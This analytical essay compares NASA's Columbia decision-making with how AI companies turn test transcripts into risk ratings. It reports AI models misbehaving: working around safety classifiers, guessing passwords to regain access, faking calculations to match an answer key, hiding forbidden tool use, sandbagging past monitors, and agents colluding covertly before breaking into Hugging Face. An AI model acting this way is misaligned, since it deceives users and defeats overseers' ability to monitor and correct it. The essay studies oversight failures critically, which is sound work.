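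NASA normally required engineers to show that a shuttle was safe, but the Board found that during Columbia's flight, managers required them to show that it was unsafe. Lund had described the same reversal happening on the night before Challenger's launch. In Columbia's case, United Space Alliance also told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". To establish that need, the engineers had to show that the damage was probably serious, which they could not do without pictures.

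The same problem can arise with any ambiguous evidence, because a finding may be too weak to justify the test that would strengthen it. A company or agency can avoid this by requiring less evidence to run a test than to take the disruptive action that might follow.

Suppose managers put the chance of fatal damage at 2%. An inspection would detect such damage 80% of the time and give a false alarm 1% of the time. Finding damage would raise the estimate to 62%, and finding none would lower it to 0.4%. If a rescue would work half the time, inspecting the wing would save the crew in 0.8% of cases, or one in 125. With seven lives at stake, that seems well worth losing a few hours of experiments. But a manager who requires at least a 50% chance of fatal damage before ordering an inspection will never order one on this evidence.

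The belief that nothing could be done mattered as much as the demand for proof, because an inspection would save nobody if rescue were impossible. Managers had not tested that belief either. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to study what it could have done. NASA found that it might have been able to launch the shuttle Atlantis on a rescue mission by 10 February, five days before Columbia would have lost its ability to remove carbon dioxide from the cabin air. This would have been challenging and would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam. NASA considered a repair in orbit much less promising.

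The Board thought a rescue was conceivable only if managers had established the danger before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. NASA's study assumed that managers would request pictures by the third day, find them inconclusive and send astronauts out to inspect the wing on the fifth. On that timetable, Page's request offered the best chance of a rescue, because Rocha's did not come until the afternoon of the sixth day. The five-day margin might have allowed for some delay, but Hale had already taken five days to act on Page's request.

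The managers had some reason to be cautious about requesting pictures. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 debris marks, and NASA could not have interrupted every flight to examine them. The engineers had reported no danger to the flight, and by 26 January Rocha was more comfortable with the analysis. But United Space Alliance had initially classed this strike as outside previous experience. Managers also rejected the pictures without learning what taking them would require or what they would show. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do.

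### The slide that Tufte took apart

Edward Tufte's analysis, which the Board included in its report, made one slide from the 24 January briefing famous. The slide's headline was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant that Crater had predicted deeper damage than tests with small pieces of foam had produced, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the tiles had a safety margin.

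The main caveat came in the last two lines. The first described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database". The second gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches (31 litres), compared with 3 cubic inches (0.05 litres) in the tests, but did not state that this was 640 times larger. The Board later estimated the volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the test size.

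Tufte also pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times with different meanings. In one line the word described how far Crater had overestimated damage in small tests, in another it described tile damage that could kill the crew, and in the caveat it meant a 640-fold difference in size. None of these uses referred to statistical significance.

The Board's figures show where the test data fell short.

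| Property of the foam | Range in which Crater was valid | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |
| Density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Diameter | 0.4–2 inches | 6 |
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 |

The foam's speed and density were within the tested range, but it was much larger than the pieces tested. According to the equation, a piece with 400 times the volume of another, but the same shape, density and speed, will penetrate about seven times as deep. The team assumed that the margin found with small pieces would still hold at that size, but nobody had tested this.

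Blaming the slide for the accident goes too far, because the Mission Management Team heard McCormack's summary without seeing the slide. The engineers in the earlier briefing had also stressed the uncertainties aloud, and the headline reflected their belief that Crater overstated the damage. A clearer slide about tiles would not have drawn attention to the leading-edge panels, which the briefing barely covered.

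A similar loss occurred before Challenger, when an 18-page analysis was reduced to one chart. The Board nevertheless concluded that the poorly constructed Columbia slides had played down the assumptions and uncertainties. Slides may make uncertainty absorption easier by giving the conclusion the most prominent place, but McCormack did much the same in speech, telling the meeting he was "jumping to the conclusion" and mentioning the uncertainty at the end. A technical paper might have helped if someone on the Mission Management Team had asked for one and read it.

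### Why the reforms of 1986 did not hold

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office in July 1986 but, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, did not give its head direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it by 2003.

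Other changes weakened the system further. In 1996 NASA gave one contractor most of the work of running the shuttle, including many safety checks, and lost experienced engineers of its own. A review team warned in 1999 that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk and that workers' concerns were not reaching senior managers. By then NASA was under pressure to cut costs and to fly more often so it could build the space station.

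NASA had been more alert for a time after Challenger. In December 1988, on the second shuttle flight after that accident, debris damaged Atlantis, and Mission Control asked the crew the next day to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, so its crew would have needed a spacewalk to inspect the damage, but its managers did not even request pictures taken from the ground. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this contrast as a sign that NASA had forgotten what it had learned.

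The safety office's lack of power is only part of the explanation. NASA's most senior safety official heard about the possible request for pictures on 22 January and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. Safety representatives also attended the Debris Assessment Team's meetings without challenging its work. More authority would have helped only if safety staff had been willing to use it, which is one reason the Board looked beyond NASA's formal structure. It argued that investigators too often stop at the broken part and the person closest to it, and that replacing both leaves the organisation's habits unchanged.

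Vaughan gave a similar explanation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, summarises her view that the culture behind Challenger had survived. That culture combined pressure for business-like efficiency and production with loyalty to hierarchy and rules. This fits Ham's search for an official "requirement" and Rocha's unsent email. But Vaughan's agreement with the Board is not independent confirmation, because she largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents (chapter eight), according to the same history. Some people at NASA came to agree with her. In Hond's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), Vaughan recalls a woman at a NASA lunch who wept and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

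### When the request is for compute

An AI company could plausibly fall into the same trap. Suppose a researcher sees a few transcripts in which a model seems to hide what it is doing. To find out whether the model does this regularly, the researcher asks for a large amount of computing power or a pause in the training run. A manager with a launch date first asks for evidence that the model is misaligned. The researcher has only the transcripts, because getting better evidence would require the computing power or the pause.

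The manager may be right to refuse some of these requests. If there is a 2% chance of a serious problem and the check would find it half the time, a one-day pause is worthwhile only if catching the problem in time would prevent more than 100 times the harm the delay causes. That may well be true of a model that could do great damage, but arguing over whether the transcripts prove misalignment won't settle it.

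AI companies can save a copy of the model and test it while training continues, an option NASA did not have with the shuttle. The check takes computing power and staff time but doesn't delay training, although the company must still decide what the model may do in the meantime. But a clean result would be less reassuring than a clear photograph of an undamaged wing, because the model might have detected that it was being tested.

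OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts puts the burden of proof on staff who want to keep an activity running. But a researcher's three odd transcripts may not trigger such an alert, and the researcher would then still have to persuade someone to fund the check.

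## How test transcripts become a risk rating

A company with millions of test transcripts can't describe each one to a manager, so it has to reduce them to a few figures, and often to a phrase. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its new model, Claude Opus 5, as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes most of the steps behind that rating, in enough detail for readers to compare the rating with the underlying findings.

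### From 1.5 million episodes to two words

| Step | What Anthropic did | What drops out | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Screened 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning | The other 85% | Staff who design the screening |
| Flagging | Had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and pick out notable behaviour | Most of the wording, and anything Opus 4.8 judged unremarkable | Opus 4.8 and the people who instructed it |
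| Reading | Had Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, while a person checked notable claims | Whatever neither the summaries nor the sample brought up | The Claude models, then that person |
| Sorting | Grouped cases under headings such as overconfident answers | Other explanations of the same case | The authors of the assessment |
| Counting | Gave rates, such as less than 0.01% of monitored completions | Most of the differences between cases | The same authors |
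| Comparing | Set the results beside earlier models and a list of ways a model could help cause a catastrophe | Behaviour that fits nothing on the list | Whoever wrote the list |
| Rating | Called the risk very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview | The figures | Anthropic's risk assessors |
| Summarising | Called the risk "very low" | The comparison with earlier models | The authors of the summary |

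Rare behaviour is most likely to be missed between flagging and reading. Four hundred transcripts out of 1.5 million is about one in 3,750. Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would appear about 150 times in the 1.5 million, but a random sample of 400 would have only a 4% chance of including a single case. Anthropic therefore relies on Opus 4.8 to detect rare behaviour.

The method did reveal that in a surprising number of episodes, Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In one, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then told the user about an analysis it had never done.

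Reporting a finding as a rate can make it look smaller than it is. A rate below 0.01% sounds negligible, but across ten million completions it could mean nearly 1,000 cases. A manager might want the number of cases when deciding whether to investigate, but needs the rate to compare two models.

The last step is the easiest to check, because both versions are in the same document.

| Body of the card | Executive summary |
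|---|---|
| Risk is "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview" | Risk is "very low" |
| Monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion" | Monitoring found no "oversight evasion" |
| A version of the model from partway through training, logged out of a service by accident, guessed common passwords and then found another way in | There were rare cases of "attempting to access a service illegitimately" |

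The second row matters most, because leaving out three words turned a narrow denial into a broad one. The body of the card also describes a version of Opus 5 that worked around a safety classifier that had mistakenly blocked its code. Many people would call that evading oversight, even though it was not a long-term strategy. The executive summary mentions attempts to circumvent classifiers two sentences before the denial, so a careful reader would catch this, but someone who remembers only the denial would miss it.

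### How the label decides the response

One of Anthropic's cases shows how much the risk rating depends on how transcripts are sorted. In an evaluation, Opus 5 calculated an answer of 3,300 to a multiple-choice question, but 3,300 was not one of the options. It tried to guess which option the answer key contained, then gave the user a calculation that seemed to lead to that option. Its reasoning shows that it left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

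| Label | What went wrong, on this reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | The question had no correct option | Rewrite the question |
| Misconfiguration | Someone loaded the wrong options or answer key | Correct the set-up and run the test again |
| Reward hacking | The model looked for the grader's answer instead of solving the problem | Change the grading |
| Misalignment | The model knowingly misled the user about its work | Look for the same behaviour elsewhere and limit the model's use meanwhile |

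Under the first two labels, nobody has a reason to ask about the model. Anthropic instead listed the case among misleading answers, which it saw in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. But when rating the risk, it separated out occasional rule-breaking "in pursuit of task success", such as the password guessing, and said this did not reflect significant risk under the pathways to catastrophe it had listed.

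One of the main disagreements about these ratings is whether that distinction is sound. Anthropic is asking whether a model has dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and a model that breaks a rule to finish someone's task does not seem to have them. But breaking the rule is itself misalignment, and a model can do damage without any hidden goal, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test.

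A model with a task-related motive can still be deceptive. In another case, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a tool its instructions had forbidden and did not tell the user. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with software that translates it into words. The output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its actions and had some awareness of being "deceptive" or "dishonest". Such translations are interpretations, so the output is a lead rather than proof.

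OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Up to that point, OpenAI had recorded level 4 only in false alarms and in artificial cases made to test the monitor. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring if such plans are hard to recognise, because each part of a plan may then be counted as a separate level 3 event.

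### One label for a changing risk

Anthropic has described the risk from a series of increasingly capable models in nearly the same words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which came out a month before Opus 5, rates the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models, and includes that qualification in its executive summary.

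The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk is rising even though the label stays the same, because models are becoming more capable faster than alignment techniques are improving. Anthropic's own qualifications support the first part of this argument, that the risk is rising. A label with no stated upper limit cannot show how far it has risen. If "very low" covers everything under 1%, the risk could rise sixteenfold, from 0.05% to 0.8%, and an executive who read only the labels would see no change.

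Keeping the label is defensible. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and a figure such as 0.3% would imply knowledge that Anthropic does not have. The rating reflects safeguards as well as the model's behaviour, so it can reasonably stay the same when the findings about behaviour get better or worse. By most of Anthropic's measures, Opus 5 behaved better than the models before it. But the label would be more informative if Anthropic had said beforehand which findings would change it.

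### What OpenAI's overview left out about Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a long system card and a web page, *Safety overview* (2026), that lists the seven most important points. The fifth is that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI openly explained that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there, and can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct it to.

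The system card is more worrying than the overview. In it, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and gives figures. One set of tests measured how often models followed instructions to change the style or content of their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI adds that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overview omits this forecast, although it may be the most useful information for someone deciding whether to train the next model.

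The overview also describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which testers push the model to evade monitors. This is true of the evasion tests. But even when nobody was pushing Astra, monitors that read its chain of thought did worse than with Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions also did worse, while those that saw only its actions did better.

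Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed about a month later, used stronger language than either document. In a post quoted by The Stack, he wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend" and that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now".

The decline also matters for the overview's third point, that Astra is better aligned. To support it, OpenAI had each model continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference much too large to be chance. But OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

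A drop in detection that large seems unlikely. In simulated workplaces, where OpenAI looked at what the models did rather than what they wrote, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the claim of "roughly half as many flags" depends on a detection method that OpenAI itself found was getting weaker.

Two outside groups tested Astra before its release, and the overview mentions neither result. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute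 does not yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had three days for the work, and in the samples where it measured this, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 41% or 51% of the time, depending on how long the model was set to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. OpenAI printed this conclusion in the system card, but any OpenAI leaders who relied on the seven points would have read that Astra was better at "staying within its authorized scope".

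### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. It has mostly accepted the ratings but disputed the arguments for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day as the report it assessed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, grades each claim separately. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The model might have recognised many of the tests as artificial, and people had seen it misbehave in minor ways that the assessment had missed. Anthropic had also relied on Claude Opus 4.5 to grade some tests, including small trials of whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor,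 would overlook bad behaviour by a copy of itself.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about rule-breaking in pursuit of a task. It thought such failures were weak evidence of some misaligned goals, even if not of a coherent plan. It also noted that Anthropic had never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count against its conclusion, so there was no threshold to compare the misalignment findings with.

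Anthropic disclosed some corrections only because the reviewers asked. It told METR privately that one of its automated scans had failed on 4% of training environments, and that an experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological faults. Anthropic had probably overstated how well the model hid sabotage in that experiment. Learning this made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

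METR (2026) agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and said it would otherwise have been less confident. That record is some evidence of safety, but it could also be luck, and nobody can yet tell which. NASA came to trust the space shuttle's O-rings on similar evidence before the Challenger disaster. METR's review could not have affected the release of Opus 4.6 because it was published afterward.

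The sharpest disagreement was over a different section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic revised the report, but METR still judged the support inadequate in the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

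Suppose 16 employees receive a survey, 15 say "no", one does not reply, and the summary reports 16 noes. The miscount barely changes the statistics, since 15 noes are compatible with up to about 18% of all staff thinking "yes", and 16 with up to about 17%. The small sample is a far bigger problem. But the person who did not reply may have been the one with doubts, and the summary counted that person as a "no".

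Anthropic still relies heavily on its staff's impressions. Opus 5 beat the top human benchmarks on all but two of the research tasks that the company once used to rule out dangerous ability, so those tasks can no longer rule it out. Anthropic said the most significant factor in its July decision was that staff had used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. It also cited internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but it publishes only a limited amount of this data for competitive reasons.

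Outside review is still mostly voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but did not, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases and to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Such investigations could test a label such as "reward hacking" independently of the company that assigned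 it.

### Had OpenAI's models crossed its own line?

A rating matters most when a rule attaches a consequence to it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous cybersecurity ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised that at this level it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

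In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked outsiders whether this met the definition of Critical. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought it did, on a plain reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the incident looked "awfully like" Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

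OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical. It replied that the incident was unprecedented and that it would publish a technical report after a review.

The critics' reading is plausible but not certain. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. Perhaps a model would have to take control of an operating system at its deepest level to qualify. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later said that the models had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, but this alone does not show that they could break into many well-defended systems. The two sides largely agreed on what the models had done but disagreed about which word described it.

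Critics and OpenAI had a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber risk. Critics said the company had skipped the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days.

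On both occasions, OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether the model met it and stood to lose from a "yes". This does not prove that it judged wrongly, but a rule that stops work at a certain risk level has no effect while the company is still deciding whether a model has reached that level. In September OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level, which implies that it never placed GPT-5.6 Sol there.

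### AI systems as links in the chain

In the assessment of Opus 5, one Claude model summarised the training episodes, several read transcripts, and another, Claude Mythos 5, judged the results of about 3,200 simulated sessions. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to check how realistic its simulation of Astra's work was, and GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for signs that Astra was reasoning about how people would grade it. Nobody could examine this much material without such help, but the models may distort what they pass on.

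In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts to see how often the summaries drew broader conclusions. For example, a summary might turn "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". Three of the models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. Most of the models overgeneralised even when explicitly asked for accuracy.

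Those models are now several generations old, and research papers differ from transcripts of agents at work. In a safety report, the same habit could exaggerate a danger as well as play it down. "The model edited its log in 11 of 200 runs" might become "the model edits its logs". But ratings depend on negative findings, and "we saw no evasion in these tests" can just as easily become "the model does not evade oversight". The executive summary for Opus 5, whether a person or a model wrote it, broadened a denial in this way.

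Newer evidence on how reliably AI models report information is mixed. Anthropic's internal reports and early measurements suggested that when Opus 5 directs other AI agents, it can pass on their claims without checking them. The user then receives a conclusion without knowing that nobody verified it, which is a form of uncertainty absorption.

An AI reviewer has also made a report more candid. Before publishing the alignment section of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented them. Mythos 5 found the draft honest on the whole, but said it left out the problem with other agents' claims and understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident statements and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text and published a short version of the criticism. A human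 reviewer with the same access could have done this too, but might have been less willing to criticise colleagues and would have needed much longer to read the discussions.

This was one trial, and it used a model from the same company and family as the one under assessment. If Claude models share a blind spot, the summariser, the judge and the reviewer could all miss the same thing. Anthropic faces a similar problem when it measures how much of its own work is automated. In September 2026 it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A consistent error would affect the trend less than the 26% figure itself, unless newer models rate differently from older ones.

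### Could a model distort reports about itself?

An AI model can make mistakes in a summary without being misaligned. More troublingly, a misaligned model might deliberately soften the evidence against itself or a related model. In tests, researchers have already observed some of what this would require.

- Models give false accounts of their own work. Opus 5 did so in rare cases, and in some follow-up questions from Apollo, Astra repeated false claims about data it had falsified or held back corrections.
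- Models can hide things when people tell them to. Testers instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations, and it did so without the monitors noticing.
- Models sometimes act on the thought that someone is grading them, as Opus 5 did with the multiple-choice question.

No company or reviewer mentioned here has reported a model falsifying a safety summary unprompted. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself and found nothing concerning, although the trials were small. The idea that a model would protect itself or related models in this way is therefore conjecture. That it could do so consistently across thousands of summaries without anyone noticing a discrepancy is a further conjecture.

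A company could plant a known number of serious transcripts among the ordinary ones and count how many are still recognisable in the final summary. This would reduce the uncertainty even if the company couldn't determine a model's goals. OpenAI already uses artificial cases to check whether its monitor recognises the highest severity level. Tracking such cases through to the summary executives read would also measure the losses at each later step, whether they come from people, faulty software or a model hiding evidence.

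## The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks, yet agents were running the same kind of test when the intrusion began. OpenAI's August technical report gives dates for what staff saw but is much less clear about whom they told.

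### Three sightings in seven weeks

On 12 May, an agent in training could not complete a task because it had no way to reach a file it needed. It left a note on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of unauthorized internet access.

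On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They found that agents were using the Artifactory server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

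Heavy use by the agents took the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server and told its maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but agents started a new one on 8 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its breach, so the two companies were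 probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### Where each warning stopped

| Handover | What happened to the finding | Classification | What OpenAI has not said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May, from the internal team to the leaders of incident response | Those leaders did not know about the message board in early July | Not sent, or lost on the way | Whom the team told, if anyone |
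| 27 June, from responders to whoever could stop the test | On-call staff advised that it could continue | Softened, if someone else relied on that advice; overruled, if the on-call staff could decide for themselves | Who received the advice, and the reason for it |
| 27 June to 5 July, from responders to the leaders of incident response | The leaders still did not know about the board | Not sent, or delayed | Whether the responders wrote up what they had found |
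| 5–7 July, from responders to whoever approved the restart | Staff repaired and rebuilt the server | Probably reframed, as a security fault | Who approved the restart, and whether anyone raised the agents' behaviour |

The third row is based on OpenAI's statement in the technical report that the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". But responders had described the board on 27 June, so people in or near the leaders' own part of the company knew about it. OpenAI does not explain why the leaders were unaware.

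OpenAI also does not identify the leaders, and nothing in its account shows that they included Sam Altman or the board of directors. OpenAI says that its teams reported regularly to executives after they identified the scope of the activity in July, but it does not say when any executive first heard about the May and June sightings. The case is therefore evidence that a finding failed to reach the people running incident response, who are much closer to the first observers than a chief executive is.

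The advice of 27 June may have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew. ExploitGym requires models to attack software, so a responder might expect its agents to set off security alarms. Messages between agents in supposedly separate tests were harder to explain that way. If the staff had the authority to stop the run, they overruled the warning themselves. Otherwise, their advice may have been all that a more senior person heard. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who may pause an activity, which suggests that people were unsure at the time who had that authority.

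Reframing is the most likely description of what happened in early July, because the response treated the episode as a security fault. Closing the flaw was sensible, but it did not make the agents less willing to look for another. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual safety or security categories. But if nobody handling the July incident saw it as a sign of misalignment, they had no finding of misalignment to reframe. The observations that could have changed their minds had been made elsewhere, in May and June.

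The May team had seen the message board during training, and the June responders had seen one during a test. Someone who knew about both would have had reason to suspect that the models behaved this way generally, not just in one test.

They might also have noticed that impossible tasks were a common cause. The first note in May came from a task that depended on a file the agent could not reach, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators had speculated that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. OpenAI worked this out only afterwards, but a report in May that linked the board to impossible tasks would have given it a reason to remove them.

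Losing the May finding may also have affected the model. The research model that led the intrusion was in training while agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI later found that more serious forms of unauthorised communication became much more common during one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Stopping in May might have produced a model less inclined to use such channels. By 7 July, restarting the test meant using a model that had already learned to use them.

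During the intrusion, the problem was detection, because OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if the team had responded differently from the on-call staff in June.

The agents also saw the misconduct, but none of them warned anyone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents that even considered alerting OpenAI. Some agents recognised that the others were doing something wrong and refused to take part, which shows that a model can refuse to join in misconduct without reporting it.

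### "Could" in the report, "should" in the blog post

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ on whether it should have acted sooner. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post that summarises the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that the same signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the post, OpenAI also lists among the causes of the incident weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs.

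The post does not mention the 27 June alert, so someone who read only the post would not learn that staff had discovered the message board two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue. The technical report describes the alert in its main text, but the table of key events at the end includes neither the alert nor the late-May sighting. The table has dozens of entries about what the agents did and few about what people did. An executive who relied on it for a quick chronology would find no mention of OpenAI's staff before 5 July.

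The two accounts also describe the uninformed leaders differently. The report calls them the leaders responsible for incident detection and response, while the post calls them the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident. The post's description is narrower and leaves open whether other leaders knew.

Press coverage mostly used the milder verdict. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the sentence with "could". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quoted it too, but made the May sighting sound worse by stating that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI had written that an internal team observed this. If the people handling a related incident in July did not know what that team had seen, OpenAI "knew" only in a weak sense.

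### What the outside investigators did not examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported METR's examination of the intrusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI, talked at some length with nine of its researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Their report is the best independent evidence on what the agents did, but it barely covers who warned whom.

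OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, after the decisions to let the June test continue and to restart testing in July. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its plans for improvement. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of the three sightings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

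OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

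Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their claims. But an assessor who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to choose words carefully, which is a mild version of the problem that employees face.

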